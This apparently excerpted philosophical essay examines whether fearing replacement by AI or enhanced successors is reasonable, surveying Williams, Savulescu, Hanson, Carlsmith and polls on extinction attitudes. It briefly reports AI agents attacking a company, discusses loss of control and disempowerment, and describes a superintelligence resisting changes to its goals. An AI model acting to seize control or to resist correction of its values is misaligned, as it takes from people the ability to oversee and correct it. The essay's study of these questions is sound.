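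A similar problem affects the wish to defer to a superintelligence. Children who copied wiser people would have learned which berries were poisonous without tasting them, so natural selection could easily have given us a tendency to look for someone who knows better. The awe Faggella feels at the thought of consciousness spreading through the universe presumably has an evolutionary history too. If an evolutionary origin is enough to discredit the fear of death, it also discredits these feelings, and someone who rejects every evolved motive has no reason left to hand the future to anyone.

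Kahane stresses that debunking a belief can take away someone's justification for it but can't show that it is false. If natural selection entirely explained why people think human extinction would be bad, they would need some other support for that view, but anyone who thinks extinction would be fine needs support for their view too.

He also argues that debunking presupposes moral facts that don't depend on our attitudes. The complaint that evolution led us away from the truth makes sense only if there is a truth. So someone who thinks there are no moral facts can't use evolution to show that it is a mistake to fear death.

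### Williams and the human side

The debunkers and their opponents mostly argue about whether we can know what is valuable from an impartial standpoint. Williams denied that there is any such standpoint above the human one. In *The Human Prejudice* (Williams, 2008), he says that people sometimes feel human activities are absurd because the universe is so large and indifferent to them. He thinks this feeling confuses the idea that our activities fail a test of cosmic importance with the idea that there is no such test.

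The normative reading of irrelevance holds that human preferences have never had any authority. If authority has to come from the universe itself, Williams would agree that they have none, but then neither do anyone else's preferences, including a superintelligence's. Someone who concludes that human wishes don't matter is still assuming that wishes need this kind of authority to matter, and that human wishes lack it.

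Human wishes could still have a more modest authority. They can give humans reasons and matter to anyone who cares about humans. A woman's wish to live is reason enough for her to defend her life, though it won't persuade a machine that doesn't care about her.

Williams thought "she's a human being" could be a reason in itself. If we hear that human beings are trapped in a burning building, we send help without asking how intelligent they are. Critics such as Singer call this speciesism and compare it to racism. Williams thinks the two are defended differently. When racists and sexists had to justify themselves, they usually didn't just say "he's black" or "she's a woman". They made further claims about intelligence or character, and those claims were false. People who say "she's human" generally don't add anything, and he doubts that they could. They might mention language and culture, but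 it's unclear why those should matter more, from the universe's point of view, than the diversity of insects. He admits that favouring humans could still be a prejudice despite this difference.

He noticed another difference, which is that other animals can't argue with us, so the only moral question between us and them is how we should treat them. A man who thought this way about women would be prejudiced, and it would be equally foolish to think this way about a superintelligence, which could argue better than we can.

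To test the idea, Williams imagines aliens who are benevolent, reasonable and much better than we are at running peaceful societies. They have learned that too much loyalty to one's species or culture causes trouble, so they propose to rid us painlessly of our prejudices and some of our peculiarities. In a harder version of the case, the aliens study our history and conclude that things will never get better in this part of the universe until they remove us.

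Williams doesn't claim that such aliens would have to reach this conclusion. But if they did, someone who accepts only principles that any rational being could share might have to agree, and couldn't rule out that their own reluctance was one more selfish prejudice. Williams thinks the only question left would then be "Which side are you on?"

Grau quotes Singer's answer, "I'm on the side that does what is right". Singer thought it far-fetched that a fair and well-informed judge would ever decide to remove us, but if one did, and was correct, he thought we should accept the decision.

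Williams's question makes the consequences of Singer's view clear, but it doesn't refute Singer, who understands and accepts them. A reader who would resist the aliens, even after losing the argument to them, seems to be loyal to humanity for reasons that don't depend on its being the best thing available. Williams shows that this loyalty is intelligible and common, and he concedes that group loyalty often comes with lies and violence. We still need to know whether loyalty to humanity is any better than loyalty to a race.

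### Savulescu's reply and the comparison with racism

Savulescu thinks that what we really value is persons, roughly beings who are self-aware and can reason. *Partiality for Humanity and Enhancement* (Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu, 2016) supports this by changing the story of the burning building. If we heard that the people trapped inside were permanently unconscious, we would feel far less pressure to send every fire engine. So in the original story, we seem to be moved by the fact that they are persons.

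They then imagine that you can save only one of two individuals. If one is a permanently unconscious human and the other is a friendly, intelligent alien, they think you ought to save the alien. If both are persons but only one is human, they think it is at least plausible that saving the human is permissible.

Grau also describes a thought experiment by Savulescu in which half the people we know turn out to have silicon-based chemistry. We probably wouldn't mind very much, so Savulescu concludes that species doesn't matter to us. Grau replies that this shows only that the biologist's definition of a species doesn't matter to us. Our everyday idea of a human being is older than genetics and would easily extend to our silicon neighbours. According to Grau, *In Defense of the ‘Human Prejudice’* (Patrone, 2013) likewise holds that Williams did not have a purely biological concept in mind.

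If Grau is right, loyalty to humanity could extend beyond biological humans to an upload who remembers growing up next door, and perhaps to a machine that had lived among us for years. That makes the loyalty easier to defend, but it also means that the loyalty would be an objection only to replacement by strangers.

Savulescu says that self-interest can give people a reason to resist the murderous aliens even if morality tells them not to. He even says that we might have reason to create vastly superior lives "rather than continue the human line". Grau objects that Savulescu has changed the subject, because Williams wanted to know whether impartial morality could justify resistance. The objection seems fair. But Savulescu has conceded quite a lot to someone who only wants to know whether she may reasonably be afraid. His concession covers her own life, but not her hope that there will still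 be people in a thousand years.

The comparison with racism is more serious. Pugh and colleagues start from a familiar case in which you can save either two strangers drowning on one side of a pier or one person on the other. Most people think you may save the one if he is your brother, but merely sharing your race would not justify choosing him over the two. So someone who defends loyalty to the species has to explain why it is more like loyalty to a brother than loyalty to a race.

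One proposal is that a loyalty is justified if people need it to live well. People need families but live better without racism, so this would justify family loyalty but not racism. However, the theory would approve of racism if it did help people to flourish. Pugh and colleagues prefer the view that loyalty must rest on a relationship that is valuable in itself. They suggest that humans have such a relationship because they share the history in which they developed language, reasoning and the other traits that make them persons.

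They think this supports only weak reasons, which might break a tie between two persons but wouldn't let us neglect what we owe to persons of any kind. They aren't sure it supports even those. Shared history is also awkward to rely on when the successors are machines. Nations and races have histories too, and machines that people built and taught from the whole of human writing might fairly claim our history as theirs.

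All of these rescues involve beings who already exist. We don't abandon a superintelligence by deciding not to build it. Nicholas Agar, a philosopher who has written a great deal against radical enhancement, similarly argues that we have no obligation to create beings whose needs would take precedence over ours, and that if we don't create them, they have no needs. Shiller would disagree, because he thinks we should choose the happier of two possible populations. But a person can reject that claim about whom we ought to create without thinking that any existing being matters less because of its species.

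### What people would lose

In his reply, Savulescu treats loyalty to humanity as a preference for rescuing one candidate over another. Other defences of partiality start from what people already have and value.

The philosopher G. A. Cohen, whose view Pugh and colleagues discuss, defended a bias towards keeping valuable things even when we could replace them with better ones. We might reasonably refuse to demolish the Great Pyramid, for example, even if we could build a finer one on its site. A family might also keep a battered dining table because a grandfather made it. Cohen thought we have both kinds of reason to preserve human beings, because they are valuable and because "they are us". He would even have kept some of our bad features, such as envy, as part of what he wanted to preserve.

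Cohen accepted that a large enough improvement could outweigh this bias, so it can't completely rule out replacement. The bias may also be just a dislike of change. One way to check is to ask whether we would choose the present arrangement if we didn't already have it. Nobody would choose to introduce toothache if it didn't exist, so being used to it is no reason to keep it. By contrast, most people would choose to have their own children again, even after hearing that other children would have been happier.

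Agar argues in *Humanity's End* (2010) that some values are relative to a species. Experiences that humans rightly value may have no value for posthumans, and vice versa. A posthuman who can learn any language in a second might see no point in the two years a man spends learning Italian so that he can talk to his wife's mother. The man may treasure those years, and neither of them is wrong. So her life could be excellent by posthuman standards without giving him any reason to want to become like her, or to want her kind to take his place.

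This usefully corrects the idea that a single scale ranks every kind of life. But values also change a lot within a human life. A boy of six may feel sorry for adults because they hardly ever play, yet growing up usually isn't a disaster for him. Agar needs to say why becoming posthuman is more like being replaced than like growing up. A plausible answer is that children grow up slowly, among people who did it before them, and keep most of what they love. A slow enough enhancement might have those features too, and then Agar's argument would be stronger against machines than against gradual enhancement.

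Samuel Scheffler's *Death and the Afterlife* (2013) begins with a different thought experiment. Scheffler asks us to imagine living out our natural lives, but knowing that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after we die. In another version, nobody dies early, but every human is infertile and the species will gradually disappear. Scheffler thinks most of us would be deeply upset, and that many of our activities, such as slow research into cancer, would come to seem pointless. Even music and reading might lose some of their appeal. We mostly carry on despite knowing that we will die ourselves, so he concludes that in some ways the survival of people we will never meet matters more to us than our own.

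If Scheffler is right, the fear of replacement is more than a disguised wish to spread one's genes, since a childless person could feel it as strongly as anyone. She would also have a stake in what happens after her death, because the value of her everyday activities would partly depend on it.

Whether machines could take the place of those future people depends on the project. A mathematician who wants a theorem proved some day might be happy for a machine to prove it. A cancer researcher's work would be no use to machines that can't get cancer. A teacher reviving Cornish probably wants people to speak it to their babies and wouldn't be satisfied with a perfect archive. In both of Scheffler's stories nobody comes after us, so we learn less from them about a future full of artificial minds than about an empty one. They show that people need successors of some kind, and many people's projects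 need human ones.

### Where the biology claim runs out

These defences make the fear of replacement look reasonable without much help from biology. That is fortunate, because natural selection can't justify a value any more easily than it can discredit one. In a passage that Kahane quotes, the philosopher Derek Parfit called an evolutionary explanation of an attitude neutral, with one exception. The explanation undermines the argument that an attitude must be justified because everybody has it, since we would all have the attitude even if it weren't justified. So we can't infer that death is bad from the fact that nearly everyone fears it. Kahane thinks the explanation can sometimes undermine more than this, but neither he nor Parfit thinks it can support an attitude.

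An evolved origin is not enough to justify a motive, since natural selection probably also explains much of our taste for revenge and our suspicion of outsiders. Someone who defends her love of her children by saying that it is natural will have to explain why she doesn't defend revenge and suspicion in the same way. She would do better to say that she loves her children and, on reflection, wants to go on loving them.

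People also revise the motives evolution gave them. They use contraception, take vows of celibacy, adopt the children of strangers and risk their lives for causes. Street treats rational reflection as a separate influence on our values, along with natural selection and culture. A person who fears any successor might therefore come to welcome one after thinking about it, just as many people have come to care about animals they used to ignore. Biology shapes the values she starts with and makes some changes harder than others, but it doesn't determine what she will value after reflection.

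Human motives also conflict. Ted Chu, an economist, regards human nature and instincts as limiting. In *How can we Prevent Transhumans' Violent Behavior Toward Humans?* (Chu, 2014), he predicts that transhumans who inherited our instincts would be unlikely to succeed in a complex posthuman world. He expects transhumans to develop new values, and says that once they are as far beyond us as we are beyond ants, they may not even share our concepts of love, freedom, happiness and justice. He looks forward to minds that would find our deepest values rather parochial, though he isn't asking humans to die out and thinks such beings would very probably leave us alone.

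Chu is as much a product of natural selection as the woman who wants grandchildren. If he most wants intelligence to outgrow its human form, then on Hume's view he is no less rational than she is, and on Williams's view he has a real reason to work for it. She can't object that human biology rules out his hopes, since he has them, and he has no grounds to call her irrational or to claim that she is rationally required to give up her grandchildren for his ideal.

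## What surveys and experiments say people want for the human future

Chu and the woman who wants grandchildren may both be rational. Researchers can survey a large sample to estimate how many people agree with each of them. They can also change a few words of the question and see whether the answers change, which gives some idea of how firmly people hold their views.

Surveys and experiments can't show who is right. If 90 per cent of people thought human extinction would be a tragedy, a successionist could reply that the other 10 per cent had thought about it harder.

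### Is extinction worse than near-extinction?

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, asked 183 Americans whether human extinction would be bad, and 78 per cent said it would. The participants also felt strongly that someone should prevent it, with an average answer of 6.0 on a scale from 1 to 7.

The researchers then adapted a thought experiment by Derek Parfit. Participants ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80 per cent of the world's population, and one that kills everyone. Those who ranked them in that order, from best to worst, then said whether the difference was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third. Someone who chooses the second and third thinks extinction is uniquely bad, much worse than a disaster that humanity could recover from.

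The samples were 1,251 Britons, 855 Americans, 196 Oxford students and 71 people who considered reducing existential risk the most important cause. Different participants saw different versions of the question. In one version the victims were zebras, and in another the catastrophe made people sterile instead of killing them. A third version reminded participants that humanity could have a long future if anyone survived. In a "utopia" version, survival led to a very long future without war, crime or sadness. This table gives the percentage who found extinction uniquely bad:

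| Version | Britons | Americans | Oxford students | People focused on existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People die | 23 | 19 | 37 | 86 |
| Zebras die | 44 | 35 | not asked | not asked |
| People become sterile | 47 | 29 | not asked | not asked |
| People die, with a reminder of the long term | 50 | 39 | not asked | not asked |
| People die, and survival leads to utopia | 77 | 67 | 77 | 95 |

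The low figures in the top row make sense if people mostly count the dead. In a world of 8 billion, the smaller catastrophe kills 6.4 billion people and extinction kills another 1.6 billion, so the first 80 per cent of deaths looks four times as bad as the rest. But suppose humanity would recover quickly from the smaller catastrophe, and someone counts each prevented future life as equal to a death. For them, extinction becomes uniquely bad once it prevents more than 4.8 billion future lives, which is less than 40 years of births at today's rate. Most participants either didn't think about those lives or gave them little weight. The reminder roughly doubled the percentages, which suggests that many people hadn't thought about future lives.

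### What this implies about a good future without humans

The top row could give successionists some comfort. If people object to extinction mainly because of its victims, they might object much less to a replacement without any. The sterility version is the closest to Shiller's gentle replacement, because nobody dies early. But 83 per cent of the Britons and 92 per cent of the Americans who saw it still ranked universal sterility as the worst outcome and no catastrophe as the best. The sterility version doesn't exactly match Shiller's proposal, in which people choose to have fewer children and the last humans have artificial companions.

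The utopia version is harder to interpret. The large increase shows that people care about the quality of the future, but it doesn't show whether they think the happy beings in it have to be human. Participants also read that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture, so different participants might have been thinking of the lost happiness, the lost knowledge and culture, or the lost people. Successors could supply the happiness and perhaps preserve the knowledge and culture. To separate these motives, researchers would need to include an outcome in which humans die out and conscious machines enjoy the utopia instead, which no participant saw.

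The percentages also leave out some of the people whose views matter most here, because Schubert and colleagues put the question about differences only to participants who had ranked extinction last and no catastrophe first. This excluded 17 per cent of the Britons and 34 per cent of the Oxford students who saw the plain version. Some of them may have misread the question, but the excluded group would also include anyone who thinks the world would be better off without us.

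Schubert and colleagues warn against treating the answers as people's considered views. Participants who did better on a test of resisting the first answer that comes to mind were more likely to find extinction uniquely bad, so more reflection might move people toward that view. Reflection might also lead some to Shiller's conclusion, since he too asks people to take the long-term future seriously.

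### Which answers are easy to change

In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked two American samples, of 185 and 251 people, and a sample of 143 people in China whether it would be good or bad for humans to die out completely within the next century. Between 66 and 70 per cent of each sample said it would be bad, and 7 to 9 per cent said it would be good. The rest chose "neither good nor bad", an option that the 2019 study's yes-or-no question didn't offer, which may be why a smaller share said "bad" than in that study.

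Some people who chose "neither" may have thought that nobody would be around to mind, so their answer doesn't necessarily mean they are willing to be replaced. Among the Americans surveyed, the most popular reasons why extinction would be bad were the loss of all human progress, a duty to protect future generations and the pain of those who die. On average, participants thought a painless extinction was less bad than a painful one, but still bad.

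The priority people give to reducing extinction risk depends heavily on the format of the question. In the smaller American sample, where the question mentioned no competing issues, 63 per cent agreed that reducing the risk should be "the very highest priority of governments and society in general". The larger sample had to rank it against seven other issues, and on average it came sixth, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.

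In an experiment with 1,000 Americans, Coleman and colleagues asked how likely human extinction this century would have to be to deserve top priority. The median answer was 20 per cent, but it was 9.5 per cent among participants who had first answered the same question about a disaster that would kill everyone in a city of a million people. The two groups still gave almost the same answers when choosing between spending on extinction risks and spending on things like healthcare. A short course on multiplying probabilities by stakes didn't change another sample's priorities either. That these priorities hardly changed is some evidence that they reflect something people value, though they may just be habits.

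### Polls about superintelligence

Most recent polls are about whether AI is dangerous and who should control it. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* (2025), 64 per cent of 2,000 US adults thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe, and only 5 per cent supported the current fast, unregulated development. The institute's fuller analysis (2025) found that a majority still expected someone to build it. The institute campaigns on this issue, and "until it is proven safe" is an easy condition to agree to.

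YouGov used blunter wording in an older poll of 1,118 Americans, conducted in September 2023 for a think tank called the AI Policy Institute. Vox's *AI that’s smarter than humans?* reported that 63 per cent said regulation should aim to actively prevent superintelligence. According to PC Gamer's *63% of surveyed Americans want government legislation to prevent super intelligent AI*, 16 per cent disagreed and 21 per cent didn't know.

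Pollsters' wording greatly affects how frightened people seem. In September 2026, the firm Public First surveyed 2,064 US adults for Politico. According to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), 17 per cent thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20 per cent saw a significant risk and 26 per cent a moderate one. The share of Americans who fear extinction could therefore be reported as 17, 37 or 63 per cent, depending on which answers are counted. In an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll the following month, 33 per cent saw a "high risk" of human extinction from AI, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. This is close to the 37 per cent who gave one of the two strongest answers in Politico's poll.

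Options such as "don't know" also affect poll results. In the Politico poll, 48 per cent wanted to pause AI development, 31 per cent wanted to continue and 22 per cent didn't know. Among those who took a side, about 61 per cent wanted a pause, close to the Future of Life Institute's 64 per cent. In 2023, Rethink Priorities found 51 per cent support for a pause on AI research, with 20 per cent neutral, while YouGov found 58 to 61 per cent support with its versions of the question.

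The same adjustment makes an apparent change in opinion look much smaller. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* describes an earlier survey in which 30 per cent of respondents thought the pace of AI development was fine, 2.5 per cent thought it too slow and 19 per cent were uncertain, so about 49 per cent presumably thought it too fast. In October 2026, the Associated Press and the research centre NORC found that 64 per cent of Americans thought development was too fast, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). But hardly anyone was undecided in the newer poll, and if we leave out the uncertain respondents in the older survey, its figure rises to 60 per cent.

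CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) describes a September 2026 YouGov survey of 2,051 US adults. Most worried that AI would act on its own to harm people, but very few wanted to stop AI completely. Most also thought the United States had to develop AI faster than China.

### The question about successors

No large survey seems to have asked people directly whether it would be good for AIs or enhanced humans to take over from us. The polls above don't ask about merging with machines either. Someone who would happily leave the world to kind, conscious machines in a thousand years might still tell a pollster that AI is developing too fast, because she doesn't expect today's machines to be kind.

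The closest result is from the AP-NORC poll reported in the Los Angeles Times, where about 8 in 10 Americans said it was extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control. An AI under human control would not be a successor, so taken literally, a large majority opposed AI successors. But respondents may have been thinking of this year's hacking incidents rather than the distant future, and they weren't told whether the AI was conscious or had good values.

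A better question would describe the successors. Researchers could vary whether the successors are conscious, whether they remember human lives, whether existing people agreed to the change and whether some humans remain, then see which of these made people more willing to accept them. If people cared mainly about consent, for example, most of the disagreement would be about how a replacement happened, and Alexander's comparison with the alien fleet would be a good guide to public opinion.

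It is unclear whether experts would disagree about values as well as facts. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break down guests' arguments about AI on Lex Fridman's podcast. On existential risk, optimists and pessimists disagreed mainly about forecasts and causal relationships. For example, the optimist Yann LeCun and the pessimist Roman Yampolskiy both treated human extinction as unacceptable, but they differed on questions such as how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from its failures.

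Values and definitions, including what counts as genuine human connection, played a larger part when guests discussed AI companions. In one comparison, the neuroscientist Andrew Huberman didn't dispute evidence that an artificial companion reduced loneliness, but disputed whether that kind of relief was the good people were trying to measure. A debate about successors would probably resemble this one, since it also concerns whether something artificial can stand in for a person. This is only a guess, because podcast guests are an unusual sample and often left their values unstated, so the language models had to infer them.

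### How many AI developers would accept replacement?

No survey seems to support the claim, sometimes made online, that 5 to 10 per cent of AI developers would find it acceptable for AI to replace humanity.

The nearest published estimate is by Andrew Critch. In *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, he writes that surprisingly many people he has met seem untroubled by the idea of causing human extinction for the sake of some other goal, and he thinks "more than 1% of AI developers" feel this way. In another posting of the essay, *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, he expects 1 to 10 per cent of all humans to go along with an economy that gradually replaces people with machines, until it replaces them too. Critch's paper with Krueger left open whether a world of emulations would count as human extinction.

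These are Critch's impressions. He has met many more AI developers than most people have, but he didn't choose them at random, and developers who are relaxed about extinction are easier to remember than those who aren't. His guess of 1 to 10 per cent is a forecast about humans in general, not a finding about developers.

The number may also come from a misunderstanding of a real survey. AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains that in its 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median answer to each of three questions about extinction-level outcomes was a probability of 5 or 10 per cent. The questions measured how likely researchers thought such an outcome was, not how many would accept it. If every researcher put the chance at 5 per cent, the median would be 5 per cent even if none of them would accept the outcome.

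Critics question the figure even as an estimate of risk. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the researcher Thomas Dietterich argues that almost any answer to some of the questions could support alarming conclusions. Tim van Erven took part in the survey and later regretted it, partly because the questions didn't specify how AI would cause extinction.

There is better evidence that such developers exist than of how many there are. Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully* reports that a Wall Street Journal writer named Price was used to dividing AI researchers into optimists and doomers until he came across a third type, who asked, "what's the big deal, anyway?" The symposium on worthy successors attracted a few more. A random sample of 400 developers would be enough to estimate their share if everyone answered honestly. If the true share were 5 per cent, the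 sample would usually give a figure between 3 and 7 per cent. Honest answers might be hard to get, since few people want their employer to learn that they are content for everyone to die.

### Which machines people care about

If machines are to take our place, it matters whether people think the machines' lives count. Ladak, Harris and Anthis (2024) studied this with 1,163 Americans in *Which Artificial Intelligences Do People Care About Most?*. Each participant read 13 pairs of descriptions of artificial beings and chose which being in each pair it would be more morally wrong to harm. The descriptions varied at random in features such as intelligence, cooperation and appearance, so the researchers could estimate how much each feature changed the chance that people would choose a being.

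Moral judgement had the largest effect. People were 24 percentage points more likely to choose a being that acted on moral judgements to a great extent than one that didn't do so at all. Expressing emotions added 22 points, recognising emotions and cooperating with humans each added 18, and having a human-like body added 16. Autonomy added 11 and a complex program 9.

High intelligence added only 8 points, but every being in the experiment was at least somewhat intelligent, so this figure covers a smaller change than the others. Going from "somewhat" to "a great extent" added about 12 points for moral judgement and 8 for cooperation, so intelligence mattered about as much as cooperation and less than moral judgement. This suggests the public would be hard to persuade that a superintelligence deserves to replace us because it is so intelligent.

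Ladak and colleagues suggest that people see AIs as a threat, and so give them the most moral consideration only if they seem to have good intentions towards us. But participants had to choose one being from each pair, even if they thought it was fine to harm either. The sample wasn't nationally representative, and people may treat real machines differently from imaginary ones.

The descriptions also covered only behaviour and appearance, because some people think machines can't have feelings. A machine with no experiences could express emotions, cooperate and have a human-like body, so people might feel more sympathy for it than for a conscious machine that didn't look human. The polls of 2025 and 2026 are mostly about what AI might do to people, so they don't show whether people still feel this sympathy after a summer in which AI agents attacked a real company.

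## When it is reasonable to fear a successor

Polls can show how many people fear AI, but not whether their fear is reasonable. A fear is reasonable if there is a real danger to something the person has reason to care about, and if the fear is in proportion to the likelihood and severity of the harm. A man who screams at a harmless spider is in no danger. A woman who never goes outdoors for fear of lightning greatly overestimates a real danger.

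It can be reasonable to fear an unlikely event if it would be bad enough. A healthy forty-year-old has roughly a 0.2 per cent chance of dying in the next year. If she thinks there is a 2 per cent chance that a superintelligence will kill her, that is about ten years' worth of her ordinary risk, and unlike a heart attack, the superintelligence would kill her children too. She has good reason to worry. Nobody knows the right probability, because nobody knows how likely a superintelligence is to be indifferent to us, but it would have to be very low for the fear to be unreasonable.

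### Four things to be afraid of

Someone who says she is afraid of superintelligence could fear that it will kill her, that people will lose control of their future, that humanity will agree to die out, or that the beings who come after us will want different things. She can have any one of these fears without the others.

The fear that a successor will kill us needs the least explanation. A person can object to being killed without a theory about the value of the human species, and an upload or a posthuman could object just as strongly.

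Losing control is harder to define. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) describes control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Having power over things isn't enough, since a farmer with a great harvest who can't cook will still go hungry. Control also comes in degrees and at different levels, so people could keep control of their dinners and friendships while losing control of their laws. They could also lose control without any machine gaining it, for example if AI badly disrupted the food supply.

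Chin and colleagues also describe the philosopher Adam Bales's three kinds of disempowerment. In domination, AI systems actively exercise power over people. In incapacitation, they undermine people's ability to get what they want. In disenfranchisement, they play the key role in determining humanity's future. Elon Musk has long predicted that superintelligent AI would leave humans "like pet Labradors", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*. A well-kept Labrador is reliably fed, but it has no say in whether the family moves to a smaller flat or has it neutered. If we ended up like that, we would be disenfranchised but only slightly incapacitated.

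In Shiller's gentle replacement, people have fewer children until no humans are left, and nobody is killed. Whether this deserves fear depends on how freely people consent. Couples who stop having children because machines have outbid them for every house near a school have not consented. If 95 per cent of people freely chose to have no children, the other 5 per cent could still raise theirs, though in a much emptier world. Humanity would die out by consent only if almost everyone agreed, generation after generation. People who would refuse to go childless therefore have more reason to fear being pressured than to fear other people's choices.

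That leaves the fear of beings with other values, which is difficult to assess because it might apply to our own grandchildren.

### Hanson's comparison with our descendants

Robin Hanson thinks much of what people fear about AI also applies to our descendants in general. In *AI fear is mostly fear of future*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he assumes that human culture is very plastic, that cultures have changed greatly over the last 100,000 years at a rate that roughly follows technological and economic change, and that this rate will probably increase more than fiftyfold in the next century or so. If he is right, our descendants will soon have values, beliefs and behaviour very unlike ours. They will also be more powerful than we are, and some of us may still be alive and in conflict with them.

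Hanson compares this with the most dramatic fear about AI, that a single system will suddenly improve itself, conquer everything and kill us all. He finds three main differences. The AI would be made of metal and mathematics rather than flesh, the change would be much faster, and a single conquering system would be less likely to respect the property of obsolete humans. Hanson doubts that the material matters much and finds the speed implausible. He grants that human descendants might let us retire on our investments, but says this is far from certain if a decade brings as much cultural change as a thousand years would at the current rate.

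In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?*, Hanson (2023) attributes people's willingness to "other" AIs partly to prejudice against metal minds and partly to a fear of change that ignorance makes worse. He concludes that people who fear AI are mostly afraid of the future. In four decades among futurists, he has found that most people are vaguely optimistic until someone describes a distant future in plausible detail, which makes them deeply uncomfortable. He thinks earlier generations would have voted against most of the changes that produced our world if they had understood them.

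This point has some merit. A devout farmer in 1500 would probably be appalled by his secular descendants, but few of us think he should have prevented us from existing.

### Carlsmith's reply

In *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?*, part of a series of essays on otherness and control, Carlsmith reconstructs Hanson's argument. People who worry about AI fear future AIs more than future humans because they think AIs are more likely to murder everyone and to have values that would make the future worthless. Hanson denies both claims, and his conclusion that the extra fear is arbitrary favouritism towards our own group depends almost entirely on that denial.

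Hanson expects AIs to resemble us because people will design them for jobs humans do now, and because laws and social incentives will constrain them as they constrain us. Carlsmith thinks Hanson is too quick to infer that AIs that fit into the human economy will have humanlike values. A machine could be an excellent receptionist without caring about visitors. Hanson also assumes the law will keep protecting people when AIs hold most of the hard power.

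Some differences justify fear. If Bob likes to murder and you don't, it's reasonable, not bigoted, to fear for your children when Bob gets power. Carlsmith admits that people have a long history of mistaking those who are merely different for murderers. But he points out that the people most worried about AI are generally happy to care about the welfare of digital minds, so a dislike of silicon doesn't explain their worry.

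A commenter on Carlsmith's essay offered another defense of Hanson, arguing that intelligent people could unite and defeat everyone else, but don't, because they have different interests and don't think of themselves as a group. AIs might be divided in the same way. The attack on Hugging Face is some evidence against this, since about 700 agents took part. But most of them were copies of one model and had been working on similar tasks, so we can't conclude that AIs in general would side with each other against us.

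Carlsmith finds Hanson's claim about future humans more interesting than his claim about AIs. If our descendants' values would change so much, even without AI, that we would on careful reflection find the world they made worthless, we shouldn't infer that AIs are nothing to worry about. We could worry about our descendants as well. Carlsmith thinks anyone who cares about the future and accepts Hanson's factual claims has a reason to exert more control over it.

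Hanson points out that we are glad the ancient Greeks didn't make us more like them. Carlsmith answers that almost any being is glad its makers didn't give it different values. If we accidentally created a civilisation that wanted to maximise suffering, its members would be glad too. A better test is whether the Greeks would be glad, on reflection, that they left our values alone. If we could explain to Aristotle why slavery is wrong, and he came to agree, then preventing its abolition would have been a mistake by his own standards. But Hanson denies that reasoning had much to do with how values changed. In that case the Greeks might be horrified by us even after reflection, and their example gives us no reason to be relaxed about our own successors.

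Carlsmith doesn't think this makes control harmless. He imagines a boulder rolling towards a button that will create Sally, who wants only paperclips. If you divert it towards a button that will create Bill, who believes in moral rules, you haven't brainwashed Sally. But he notes that training an AI today is not much like choosing which mind to create, and that it raises more serious worries about brainwashing. He also feels some discomfort about trying to control the values of future humans, and he thinks people working on AI should feel it too.

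It's also unclear how much human values have changed. Lantz's *Tales from the Drift Wars* retells an exchange in which Katja Grace of AI Impacts asked Hanson this question, and he answered that values had changed on gender, family, work, religion, fashion and cosmology. But when Medea's children cry out as she kills them offstage, audiences today are horrified for much the same reasons as audiences in Athens were 2,400 years ago. Love of one's children has changed far less since then than opinions about gods and slaves.

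In a note added to the Overcoming Bias post, Hanson complains that people who expect human descendants to share more of our values can't explain why. Part of the explanation is that descendants who don't re-engineer themselves will have brains like ours, so they will still get lonely and dislike burning their hands. Hanson also asks how sure we are that human descendants are far less likely to kill earlier generations. We can be fairly sure about families, because throughout history old people have been physically weaker than their grown children, who have usually not killed them. We can be less sure about strangers, since conquering armies have often killed people whose values they didn't share.

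### Speed, consent and the chance to correct mistakes

Two futures could end with equally strange values and still not be equally frightening, because it matters how people get there.

If change became fifty times faster, people would live through as much change in a decade as five centuries would bring at today's rate. Such rapid change would presumably require AIs or uploads to do most of the work, because people can't think fifty times faster or raise a child in five months. This weakens a reply Hanson could make, that the change is coming with or without AI and so is no reason to be more afraid of machines. Without AIs or uploads, human values would realistically change much more slowly, which would give people time to take part in the change.

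Fear of a successor is more reasonable when people have no part in shaping what replaces them. A grandmother may hate her grandson's politics, but she helped teach him to talk, she argues with him over lunch, and her vote counts as much as his. If his views win in the end, it will be partly because people like her died and partly because he persuaded some of them, not because anyone overpowered her. People who lost out to a superintelligence might have had no influence on its values and no chance to object.

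Human societies have also reversed some terrible mistakes, partly because rulers die and their heirs quarrel. A superintelligence might never die, and with most goals, it would have a reason to stop anyone from changing them. An error in its values could therefore be permanent, which makes the possible harm far larger.

None of these reasons depends on what the successor is made of. An immortal human dictator would be frightening for the same reasons. Machines would be much less frightening if they arrived slowly and with general agreement, and if people could still vote them out of office. Someone who fears a successor on these grounds is not guilty of the prejudice Hanson describes.

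### When the successor is yourself

Enhancement could change a person's preferences. Suppose that Ruth, a nurse, buys an implant that improves her memory, then one that improves her concentration, and so on. Each upgrade also slightly changes what she cares about, so that she keeps 90 per cent of the attachments she had before it. She is still recognisably Ruth after one upgrade, but after ten she has kept only 0.9^10, or about 35 per cent, of her original attachments, and she may no longer care about nursing or her sister.

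The upgraded Ruth will probably be glad she did it. This is poor evidence that the earlier Ruth should have gone ahead, just as our being glad about our values doesn't settle what the Greeks should have wanted. People who took a drug that made them want more of it would also be glad they took it. But the earlier Ruth could be wrong too. Many teenagers would be dismayed to learn that they will one day enjoy gardening, but this change isn't bad for them.

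How the preference changed matters. If a better memory leads Ruth to notice that her patients keep coming back with the same infection, and she leaves nursing to study it, her new ambition grew out of something she already cared about. If the implant just makes her indifferent to patients, it has removed a preference without giving her a reason to drop it. Real cases would often fall between these.

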